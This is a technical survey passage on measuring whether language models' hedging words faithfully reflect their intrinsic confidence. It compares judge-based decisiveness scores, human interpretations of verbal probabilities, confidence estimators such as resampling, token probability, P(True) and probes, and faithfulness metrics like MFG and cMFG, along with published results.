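Yona and colleagues took 100 model answers, rewrote each to include a hedge such as "highly likely", and had the judge score them. They then plotted the average score for each phrase against the middle half of the human answers and reported general agreement, without a correlation. (They do report a correlation of 0.97 with human labels, but that is for their measure of intrinsic confidence.)

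Liu and colleagues ran a stricter test. They rewrote 300 answers to questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset that includes many obscure subjects, and correlated the judge's score for each answer with the average human rating of its hedge. They tried seven judge models with different prompts and kept the best combination.

| Scoring set-up, short answers | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
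|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Liu and colleagues | 0.665 | 0.643 |
| Earlier set-up of Yona and colleagues | 0.210 | 0.063 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rank orders agree. The square of the Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores account for, about 44 percent for the newer set-up and 4 percent for the earlier one. On 800 longer texts that people had rated for decisiveness, the newer set-up did about as well, with correlations of 0.680 and 0.663. The newer set-up's figures are probably slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues chose it based on its results on the same two tests.

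The poor result for the earlier set-up is surprising given the agreement that Yona and colleagues reported. Averaging may explain part of the difference. If a judge scores one "likely" answer at 0.4 and another at 1, the average is 0.7, which matches the human median even though both scores are far from it. The judge may also have been different, since Gemini Ultra is not among the seven candidates that Liu and colleagues list.

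This matters more for some results than for others. It doesn't undermine the main finding from 2024, that models given an ordinary prompt answered without any hedges even when their repeated answers disagreed. That finding only requires the judge to score plain statements near 1, which the 300 rewritten answers don't test because they all contain hedges.

Results that depend on the strength of a hedge are much less secure. Yona and colleagues also found that when prompts did produce hedges, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with intrinsic confidence. This weak link could come from the judge as easily as from the models. If a model hedged perfectly, human readers' S would always equal B. But if the judge's scores correlated at 0.21 with the human ones and its errors were otherwise random, the measured correlation between S and B would also be about 0.21. The highest correlation the judge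 could measure is probably above that for real replies, because they mix hedged and plain claims, which are easier to tell apart than two hedges. Liu and colleagues also found a weak link for most models with the better judge, and theirs is the better evidence. Small differences between models or prompts under the 2024 set-up are not very reliable, and its scores shouldn't be ranked with later ones.

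Even a high correlation would not be enough. Faithful calibration subtracts B from S, so the judge has to match the human values themselves as well as their order. A judge that placed every hedge halfway between the human value and 1 would correlate perfectly with people but would score "unlikely" at 0.6 instead of 0.2. Liu and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.635 for the longer texts. On a scale of 0 to 1, that would mean a typical miss of about 0.8, so the ratings presumably used a wider scale, and the figure is of little use for estimating errors in S.

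### One phrase, many readings

People also disagree about what these words mean. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposed fixed ranges for CIA analysts, with "probable" meaning 63 to 87 percent. A later survey asked 23 NATO officers to read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers knew Kent's scale, but their answers didn't follow it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early CIA survey, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

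Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, measured the disagreement with 924 members of the public. Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writer meant. Wintle and colleagues compared each range with the official one for that phrase, dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges. For example, if the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent and a participant answers 1 to 15 percent, the ranges share 10 of 19 points, or 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent when participants saw only the words. It rose to 66 percent when the sentence gave the official range in brackets, but a link to a table of the ranges made little difference.

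Much of the variation in what number a phrase conveys comes from differences between people. For example, "likely" may mean at least 50 percent to one reader and at least 75 percent to another. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that one person reads a phrase fairly consistently from one occasion to the next, though other work disputes this and finds that context changes the reading. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools the health literature and reports an average of 84 percent for "very likely", with wide variation both between and within studies.

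Averaging people's interpretations of a hedge can give a number that few of them would choose. Petridis and colleagues note that people split over "possible", some placing it near zero and others near 50 percent. If a model calls a claim possible and its intrinsic confidence is 0.37, its reply counts as perfectly faithful because 0.37 is the average human interpretation, but few readers will take "possible" to mean 0.37.

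Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, propose representing each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. They fit the distributions to surveys, including one of radiologists, whose reports often use phrases like "likely pneumonia". "Maybe" could be a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical, peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. To compute ECE, they divide each claim among the bins according to its phrase's distribution. With five equal bins, a "maybe" claim counts as 0.30 of a claim in the middle bin, 0.25 in each of the two beside it and 0.10 in each of the outer two. If every phrase stood for a single number, the calculation would reduce to ordinary ECE.

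This changes what counts as an error. Suppose a model says "maybe" about every claim and half of the claims are true. If "maybe" means 0.5, its ECE is zero. If "maybe" is a Beta(2,2) distribution, the ECE is about 0.19, because some readers will take the word to mean 0.3 and others 0.7, and both will be wrong. Vague wording therefore counts as miscalibration even when its average meaning is exactly right. That seems fair if the purpose is to inform readers, but it makes the resulting ECE hard to compare with one computed from stated percentages. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, extend the approach from single phrases to whole statements. (They also measure something called "faithfulness", but they compare wording with truth, so it is unrelated to faithful calibration.)

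### Whether models use hedges consistently

All of these methods interpret a model's hedges as people would, but a model might give hedges its own consistent meanings. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90 percent confident, readers would misunderstand it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

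They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. Another model extracted the hedges, and a manual check of 300 samples found few mistakes. They estimated B for each sentence by resampling. For each model and dataset, they took a hedge's meaning to be the average B of the sentences that contain it, which they call its marker internal confidence. If "probably" appears in 40 sentences whose B averages 0.8, its marker internal confidence is 0.8 for that model and dataset. They kept hedges that appeared at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as another marker.

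A number assigned to a hedge is usable only if it carries over to new questions. Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average B on one set of questions to predict B on others. Within the same dataset, the predictions were moderately accurate, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. On a different dataset, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its hedges meant in one subject would often misread them in another. For most models, the same hedge went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

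Different hedges also need to correspond to different levels of confidence, but their average confidence levels were close together. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was 8 to 29 percent of their mean. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 17 percent, but its results table has three models below that.) One explanation is that the models were confident about nearly everything, which would leave little difference for the hedges to express. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence within a dataset generally ran from 0 to 1, but a few low-confidence sentences are enough to produce that range, so this doesn't rule the explanation out. High confidence in nearly everything would also explain some of the apparent stability of stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors across datasets, 0.12, and its averages for different hedges were also the closest together.

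The models did seem to rank their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next. Most of this consistency disappeared, however, when Liu and Cohan removed the "no hedge" marker:

| Rank correlation across datasets | With "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

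Apart from the smallest Qwen model, these models reliably distinguish hedged sentences from plain ones but not one hedge from another. A user can reasonably treat "probably" as a sign that the model would be less consistent if asked again. Reading "probably" as more confident than "possibly" is riskier, at least for short factual answers. The yes-or-no test for hedges, which Yona and colleagues rejected as too crude, may capture most of what current models' hedges convey about their confidence.

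### Asking what the reader ends up believing

An evaluator can also measure calibration without translating individual phrases into numbers. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts. Suppose someone reads a paragraph about Obama and is later asked for his birth year. She might put 60 percent on 1961, 30 percent on 1962 and 10 percent on other years. Over many readings and questions, the evaluator compares the probability each reader gives her top answer with how often that answer is right. Hedges, alternatives and percentages all count to the extent that they affect the forecast, including wording such as "1961 or 1962", which decisiveness scores leave out.

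Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to meet this standard. They first sampled many paragraphs from the model on the same topic and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. A claim found in 90 percent of the samples would get about 90 percent confidence. They trained the model to write such summaries directly, then used reinforcement learning, with the reward set to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the text leads the reader to the true probabilities.

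Readers' forecasts had a clearly lower ECE with the trained model than with a version trained only to be correct, and the trained model's accuracy was similar or better. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science questions. The model's confidence statements also covered a wide range, so it had not just learned to repeat its average accuracy. Its calibration approached GPT-4's, although it had far less knowledge.

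Readers in the experiment were told to ignore what they already knew, which real readers won't do. Calibration also depends on the reader, so a text that is calibrated for someone who takes "likely" to mean 70 percent may mislead someone who takes it to mean 90. Band and colleagues still had to convert phrases into probabilities when they scored individual claims in 500 biographies. They gave the judge, Claude 2, a short list of phrases with probabilities from a human study and had it infer the probabilities of other phrases.

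This is a form of classical calibration, with the reader's forecast in place of S. The first training step matches wording to resampling agreement, as faithful calibration would, but the final reward depends only on the correct answer. That reward would train the model that learned from conspiracy channels to hedge its falsehood, whereas faithful calibration would have it state the falsehood without hedging.

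## Estimating the model's own confidence

To check whether a model states such a falsehood faithfully, an evaluator has to estimate B, the model's own confidence, because it can't be observed directly. The four main methods are to count how often repeated answers agree, read the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, ask the model whether its answer is true, and train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of work on models' self-assessment, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) suspect that the choice of method explains much of the inconsistency between studies, but they find little systematic research on that choice.

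| Estimator | What the evaluator needs | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling agreement | Repeated replies and a judge to compare them | How often the model makes a compatible claim when asked again |
| Token probability | The probability of each token in the reply | How likely the model is to produce this exact wording |
| Asking whether the answer is true | A second call, preferably with token probabilities | How readily the model endorses the answer when shown it |
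| Probe | The model's internal activations | Whatever the evaluator trained the probe to predict |

### Counting agreement among repeated answers

The earlier birth-year example, in which 13 of 20 replies agreed, left out replies that neither support nor contradict the claim. Liu and colleagues handle these in their 2025 paper. They split the original reply into claims, generate 20 further replies to the same question, and show a judge model one claim and one further reply at a time. The judge decides whether the two are consistent. A yes scores 0, a no scores 1 and an unclear case scores 0.5. Intrinsic confidence is one minus the average score:

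$$B = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k$$

Here K is the number of further replies and x_k is the score of reply k. The procedure is adapted from SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method for detecting hallucinations. Because the judge checks one claim at a time, the procedure also works for long replies that make different claims in a different order.

Suppose the original reply gives Obama's birth year as 1961. Of the 20 further replies, 12 also give 1961, five give another year, and three give only his birthplace, Honolulu, so the judge marks those three as unclear. The scores add up to 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so B = 1 − 6.5/20 = 0.675.

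The value of B depends on how unclear replies are scored. Yona and colleagues subtract only the replies that contradict the claim, which would make B 0.75. Counting only explicit agreement would make it 0.60. The gap widens if the model often declines to answer. If 12 of the 20 replies were "I don't know" and the other eight gave 1961, B would be 1 under the contradiction rule, 0.70 with half scores for unclear replies, and 0.40 if only explicit agreement counted. A value of 1 is hard to defend when the model declined to answer most of the time.

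Yona and colleagues had a good reason to look at contradictions, though. An older method (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. If a model answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half, the answers fall into separate groups, because "Hawaii" doesn't imply "Honolulu". The model looks unsure of Obama's birthplace even though its answers don't contradict each other. Language models often add detail in this way, so the problem is common.

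Kuhn and colleagues use the groups to calculate semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Here p_g is the share of answers in group g. With shares of 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for four different years, the entropy is 0.98. If all the answers other than 1961 gave the same year, the shares would be 0.65 and 0.35 and the entropy would fall to 0.65, though the share agreeing with 1961 would not change. Entropy describes the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the original reply gave the most common year or the rarest one. It also isn't a probability, so an evaluator can't subtract it from S. It is more useful for flagging likely errors. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task.

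Agreement can also be low for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. For example, a question about when a Harry Potter film came out has more than one right answer, because the user could mean the premiere or the general release. Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to exclude ambiguous questions, though they acknowledge that their filter for one of the two datasets may be imperfect.

The prompt can also affect both a model's answer and how it is worded. One model in the 2024 study, asked plainly who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, named Harold Pinter. Given instructions and examples that encouraged hedging, it answered that the writer was probably Alex van Warmerdam, who did write and direct a 1996 film of that name. To check whether a hedged reply is faithful, an evaluator should therefore generate the repeated answers with the same prompt that produced the reply.

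### How far off an estimate from 20 replies can be

If the 20 replies are independent, the standard error of B is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the square root of 20. In the example with three unclear cases, this is 0.44/4.47, or about 0.10. The approximate 95 percent range for B is 0.48 to 0.87, so 20 replies are not enough to distinguish a model that is close to evenly split from one that is fairly consistent.

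Unanimous replies also leave some doubt about the model's confidence. A model that would contradict a claim 14 percent of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of producing 20 replies that all agree with the claim.

Liu and colleagues chose 20 replies per question because earlier work found little benefit from more, and they add that 10 is generally enough in similar set-ups. Twenty may be enough to compare models over 1,000 questions, but it is too few to judge whether one particular hedge was justified. Halving the standard error takes four times as many replies. Averaging over many questions doesn't completely remove the effect of sampling error, because faithfulness scores, like ECE, use absolute gaps. A model that stated 0.65 whenever its true rate of agreement was 0.65 would still show an average gap of about 0.08 with 20 replies.

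### Temperature and beam search

Temperature changes agreement even though the model stays the same. The table applies the temperature formula to the earlier example with four possible birth years.

| Temperature | Share of replies giving 1961 | Share giving 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

A reply that conveys 0.65 confidence would be perfectly faithful at temperature 1 and 24 points underconfident at 0.5. Lower temperatures raise B for the model's most likely answer and lower it for the others. In real replies, temperature also affects the words before the year, including any reasoning, so its effect is harder to predict.

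Sampling at temperature 1 has the advantage of leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. But a user who asks a chatbot the same question again gets replies at whatever temperature the product uses, and that temperature is the relevant one if "I am confident" is supposed to mean that the model would repeat its answer. Evaluators who compare models should at least use the same temperature for all of them, although some providers don't allow this.

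Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 1 but report that they obtained the 20 replies by beam search, which does not sample randomly. At each step, beam search extends every partial text with possible next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. It ends with 20 different strings that are among the most probable the model could write, and running it again gives the same 20.

The share of these strings that agree with a claim can be far from the share of random replies that agree with it. Suppose each of the four years in the example has only one possible wording. A beam search that keeps four strings returns each year once, so agreement with 1961 is 0.25 instead of 0.65. Beam search can also overstate agreement. Suppose the model can express 1961 in 20 ways, each with a probability of 0.0325, and can name other years in 35 ways, each with a probability of 0.01. The model would still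 give 1961 in 65 percent of random replies, but all 20 strings from the beam search would name 1961, so B would be 1.

The standard error above doesn't apply to beam search, because it assumes independent draws. Weighting each string by its probability would help, but Liu and colleagues' formula counts all replies equally. They may not have used plain beam search for every model. Some software draws candidates at random within the beam, which would give the temperature setting a purpose, but the strings are still selected together for the same 20 places, so they aren't independent. Commercial interfaces generally don't offer beam search, so the replies from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini probably came from ordinary sampling. If so, B isn't quite the same measure for all 16 models, and small differences between open and commercial models are not reliable.

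### Reading the token probabilities

An evaluator who can see token probabilities doesn't have to generate repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

The probability of the whole reply measures confidence in the wording along with the claim. If the reply is just "1961", the probability might be 0.65. If it is "He was born in 1961", and each of the first four words has a probability of 0.8 because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, the probability falls to 0.65 × 0.8⁴ = 0.27, even though the model is just as sure of the year. The geometric mean of the five probabilities corrects for length but gives 0.77, which mixes the probability of the year with the probabilities of the other words.

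For short answers, the evaluator can use only the probability of the token that states the fact. This stops working when the model reasons first. Once the model has concluded in its reasoning that the year was 1961, it will give 1961 a probability close to 1 in the final answer, even if another attempt at the reasoning would have led to 1962. Moran and Whiting avoided token probabilities partly for this reason, and partly because not all providers reveal them. To find out how much the conclusion varies, the evaluator has to resample the reasoning.

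### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True) in 2022. The evaluator shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and takes the probability of the token "A" as the confidence. If the provider hides token probabilities, the evaluator can ask many times and count how often the model chooses A.

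P(True) has one clear advantage over the other estimators that don't need internal activations: it is meant to be a probability that the claim is true, which is also what decisiveness measures. But it depends on the model's assessment of itself, so it is close to another form of stated confidence. If a model has learned to rate whatever it has just written as true, S and P(True) will both be high, and comparing them will make the model look faithful even when its answers vary.

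Moran and Whiting asked models whether they could solve mathematical problems before attempting them. Reasoning models often worked through the problem anyway and then reported whether they had succeeded. Their yes or no therefore reflects one attempt, which makes it more like a single resampled answer than an inspection of the model's confidence.

### Training a probe on the activations

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) and outputs a probability. To train one, the evaluator runs labeled claims through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and fits the classifier to them. The probe can then score new claims without the model generating any further replies. The predictor that Mielke and colleagues trained for BlenderBot worked similarly. Outsiders can't use probes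 on closed models because providers don't release the activations.

The meaning of a probe's output depends on its training labels. A probe trained on true and false claims estimates the probability that a claim is true, and it may use information that doesn't influence what the model says. Its output therefore predicts Y and doesn't necessarily measure the model's own confidence. An evaluator who wants a substitute for resampling that takes less compute would train the probe on agreement rates instead.

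Truth probes have also tended to work poorly on claims unlike those in their training data. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations often lack the information needed to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They acknowledge the opposing view that the information is there but researchers need better ways to extract it.

### How much the choice of estimator matters

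Liu and colleagues compared several estimators on 1,000 questions from PopQA, using an ordinary prompt. The table gives their summary score for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, and the score from their main experiment with resampling.

| Model | Resampling | Reply probability | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
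| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Only the estimate of B is meant to differ between columns, yet the same model can look mediocre or almost completely unfaithful. A score of 0.01 requires an average gap of 0.99 between S and B. Since the models nearly always sounded certain, P(True) for the smallest Qwen model must have been close to zero almost everywhere. That more likely reflects how a small model handles a choice between A and B than a deep lack of confidence in everything it says. (The formula printed for reply probability is one minus the probability, which measures doubt. If Liu and colleagues used it without reversing it, that column is not comparable with the others.)

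They chose resampling because it is well established, works without access to a model's internals, and the alternatives aligned poorly with decisiveness in early tests. The last reason is a bad one because the study was meant to measure alignment between decisiveness and B, so choosing an estimator for its alignment will tend to make models look more faithful. Their main conclusion still holds, since they found poor faithfulness even with the most favourable estimator, but a faithfulness score means little unless the estimator is reported with it.

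### Repeating an answer and being right

Comparing decisiveness with resampling agreement makes sense only if the chance that a claim is true and the chance that the model will repeat it are on the same scale. They may not be, because a model can repeat the same false claim across samples.

The model that learned from conspiracy channels repeats its falsehood every time, so its B is 1, and a hedge that conveyed a confidence of 0.5 would receive a faithfulness score of only 0.5. Such errors also occur outside thought experiments. Simhi and colleagues found highly confident false answers consistently across models and tasks, according to the survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues.

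The two scales coincide if the answers a model gives 65 percent of the time are right 65 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. A model whose stated confidence always equalled B would then be classically calibrated too:

$$E[Y \mid B = b] = b \ \text{ and } \ S = B \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[Y \mid S = s] = s$$

A perfectly faithful model expresses 90 percent confidence in an answer that it gives 90 percent of the time. If such answers are right only 70 percent of the time, the model is overconfident by 20 points at that level.

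Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when to expect this match. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and compared how often each model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was correct. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, the two matched well on a range of question-answering tasks.

Their explanation starts from the training objective for predicting text, the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. Suppose a base model gives its most frequent answer 80 percent of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. It could improve its score by moving some probability to other answers on those questions, and training should make this adjustment if it is easy. It is easy only if the model's internal state reflects the distribution of its possible answers before the answer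 begins. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that the match would fail when a model reasons at length before answering, because the answer then depends on reasoning not yet written. They also expected it to fail after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than accurate prediction of text. Their experiments supported both predictions.

This is awkward for faithful calibration, because most people use instruction-tuned models, and increasingly ones that reason before answering. For these models, a high B is a less reliable sign that an answer is true. But OpenAI's o1-preview had both kinds of training, and its answer frequencies still roughly equalled its accuracy on SimpleQA. An evaluator who wants to treat B as a probability of truth should check that B matches accuracy for the model and questions being evaluated, which requires an answer key.

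A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still not separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulated a model whose calibration resembles a reliability diagram from Nakkiran and colleagues. The simulated model was wrong 25 percent of the time and its confidence was well calibrated, but its AUROC was only 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5 percent would have discarded 52 percent of its correct answers.

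### Whether the model has a belief to match

Describing B as the model's own confidence suggests that the model has a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence, and that the estimators measure it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, as a factual claim. They consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the current evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have them, most published attributions could be false, because the experimental techniques may not track them. The disagreement between estimators illustrates this concern, since P(True) and resampling agreement can't both be the credence of a model that gets 0.01 with one and 0.55 with the other.

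Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, coherent across logically related claims, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Accuracy or coherence alone is not enough. Some probing methods search for a pattern in the activations that assigns a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, but Herrmann and Levinstein expect that many patterns would pass this test and that most of them would have nothing to do with belief. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree and note that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation.

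Coherence is a fair test of resampling agreement as well as of representations inside the model. When a model answers "When was Obama born?" many times, the shares of replies giving each year can't add up to more than 100 percent. But the shares can be inconsistent across differently worded questions. The model might give 1961 in 65 percent of its replies, yet say yes 90 percent of the time to "Was Obama born in 1961?" and 40 percent of the time to "Was Obama born in 1962?" These rates can't all reflect one coherent degree of belief.

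Yona and colleagues can reply that faithful calibration doesn't require a belief in this demanding sense. A model has a definite probability of giving each answer, and a hedge can match that probability well or badly. They regard the probability as available to the model in principle because it follows from the model's weights. But that doesn't mean the model can access it while writing, and evaluators need 20 replies to get a rough estimate.

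Moran and Whiting's comparisons of pairs of models suggest that models have little such access, at least when asked directly. A model's yes-or-no judgements predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. Moran and Whiting also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgement with its result. This preserved how well each model's judgements predicted its own results but removed any shared sense of which questions were hard. On most benchmarks, differences in confidence between two models predicted differences in performance better in the shuffled data than in the real data. Almost all the useful information in the real judgements therefore seems to be shared between models.

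They also asked one or two models per benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times at temperature 1, and used the share of yeses to predict which questions the model would get right. The average judgement of all 20 models did better in six of seven comparisons and practically tied in the other:

| Benchmark and model | AUROC from the model's own 20 judgements | AUROC from the average of 20 models |
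|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Academic subjects, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Legal reasoning, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |

This comparison is weaker evidence than the shuffling test, because an average over many models is usually less noisy than one model's opinion. It also used fairly old models. There is also contrary evidence. Binder and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside models, which suggests that training can give a model some access to itself that outside models lack.

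Moran and Whiting's result is evidence against estimating B by asking a model about itself. It isn't evidence against resampling, which they didn't test, because resampling measures the model's own behaviour directly. The result matters more for S. If hedges draw on the same shared sense of difficulty, a model could score fairly well on faithfulness by hedging whenever a question looks obscure, because its own answers often vary on those questions. Yona and colleagues identify this shortcut as a risk in the 2026 paper. An evaluator could test for it by collecting questions on which one model repeats its answer and another gives varying answers, then checking whether only the second model hedges.

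## Computing a faithfulness score and reading it correctly

Once an evaluator has values of S and B for every claim in a reply, scoring the reply takes little arithmetic. Yona and colleagues take the absolute gap between the two values for each claim, average the gaps and subtract the result from 1:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |S_j - B_j|$$

Here n is the number of claims in the reply. A score of 1 means the certainty expressed in each claim exactly matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it.

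### Scoring one reply

In the Obama reply, the plain claim that he is an American politician has S = 1, and B = 1 if all 20 repeats are consistent with it. The hedged birth year has S = 0.6 and B = 0.65, as before. The gaps between S and B are 0 and 0.05, so the reply scores 1 − 0.05/2 = 0.975. The table compares this reply with two others that word the same claims differently.

| Wording | Gap, politician | Gap, birth year | Score |
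|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge on the birth year | 0 | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| No hedge | 0 | 0.35 | 0.825 |
| Hedge on "politician" instead | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.625 |

The last row shows why decisiveness and confidence have to be compared claim by claim. When the hedge is on the wrong claim, average decisiveness (0.80) nearly matches average confidence (0.825), but both claims mislead the reader.

The middle row shows a weakness of averaging over claims. The reply states a doubtful date without hedging but still scores 0.825 because it also contains an obvious fact. If it contained nine obvious facts and the same unhedged date, it would score 0.965. Long replies therefore tend to score higher than short ones, even when their doubtful claims are worded equally badly.

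Liu and colleagues print real cases from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model they asked to hedge when unsure. They report S and B for each case, and the formula gives the score.

| Question | Answer | S | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Wars*? | Timothy Findley | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Who wrote the screenplay of *Partner*? | Uncertain, maybe Kumaar | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Who produced *Yuva*? | A.R. Rahman | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
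| Who wrote *The New Troy*? | The author is uncertain | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The second answer is wrong (the reference answer is Bernardo Bertolucci), but it is faithful because the model gave a different name almost every time. The third answer has the fault that faithful calibration is meant to detect.

The fourth answer wrongly gets the lowest score. Nearly all the repeats said that the author was uncertain or unknown, so they were consistent admissions of ignorance. The judge treated this admission as a claim and set B to 1 because the repeats agreed with it. It then gave the wording a low S for expressing doubt. Liu and colleagues present the case as misalignment, but it looks more like a refusal that the software didn't detect. Anyone who uses the score should read a sample of the lowest-scoring replies before drawing conclusions from the average.

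### From single replies to a whole model

A simple way to score a model is to average F over all its replies. Yona and colleagues call this mean faithful generation, or MFG, and point out that it can be high for a model that never hedges. If a model always sounds certain, S is always 1, so each answer's score is B and the MFG equals the model's mean confidence. On PopQA, the most confident of their models had a mean confidence of about 0.8, so it would have had an MFG of about 0.8 without hedging any answers.

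Their correction, conditional mean faithful generation or cMFG, gives every level of confidence equal weight:

$$\text{cMFG} = E_{v \sim U[0,1]}\Big[\,E\big[F \mid B = v\big]\,\Big]$$

The evaluator sorts the answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), averages F within each group, and then averages the ten results. Yona and colleagues describe the groups as "equally-sized", which has to mean equal in width, because groups with equal numbers of answers would give the plain average of F over all answers.

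Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and never hedge. Model A is very consistent, with 910 answers in the top group and ten in each of the others. Model B has 100 answers in each group. If the answers in each group average out to its midpoint, the group scores are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

| | MFG | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, mostly consistent | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Model B, evenly spread | 0.50 | 0.50 |

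cMFG correctly treats the two models as equally bad at hedging. This makes it better for comparing models, and later papers have kept it for that reason, including Eikema and colleagues and, in 2026, Liu and Cohan and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

But MFG is the better number for a user who wants to know how far the wording of a typical answer will be from the model's confidence. On questions like those in the test, Model A's average gap would be about 0.10, not the 0.50 that cMFG gives. Nine tenths of Model A's cMFG comes from 90 of its 1,000 answers, and an answer in one of the small groups has 91 times the weight of an answer in the top group.

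Both measures leave out questions that the model declines to answer, so a model gets no credit for saying "I don't know" exactly when its answers would have varied. Two prompts may also be scored on different sets of questions. In the 2024 study, models declined 1 percent of questions under an ordinary prompt but 10 percent when told to hedge if unsure.

### What the two main studies found

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from PopQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Each model answered under four prompts. One asked only for a short answer, one told the model to be less specific when unsure, one told it to hedge when unsure, and one added four worked examples to the instruction to hedge.

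| Prompt | cMFG on PopQA | cMFG on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Be less specific when unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge when unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge when unsure, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

The highest score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA with the plain instruction to hedge. No other combination scored above 0.63. The result was fragile, because adding the examples lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53, though it raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63.

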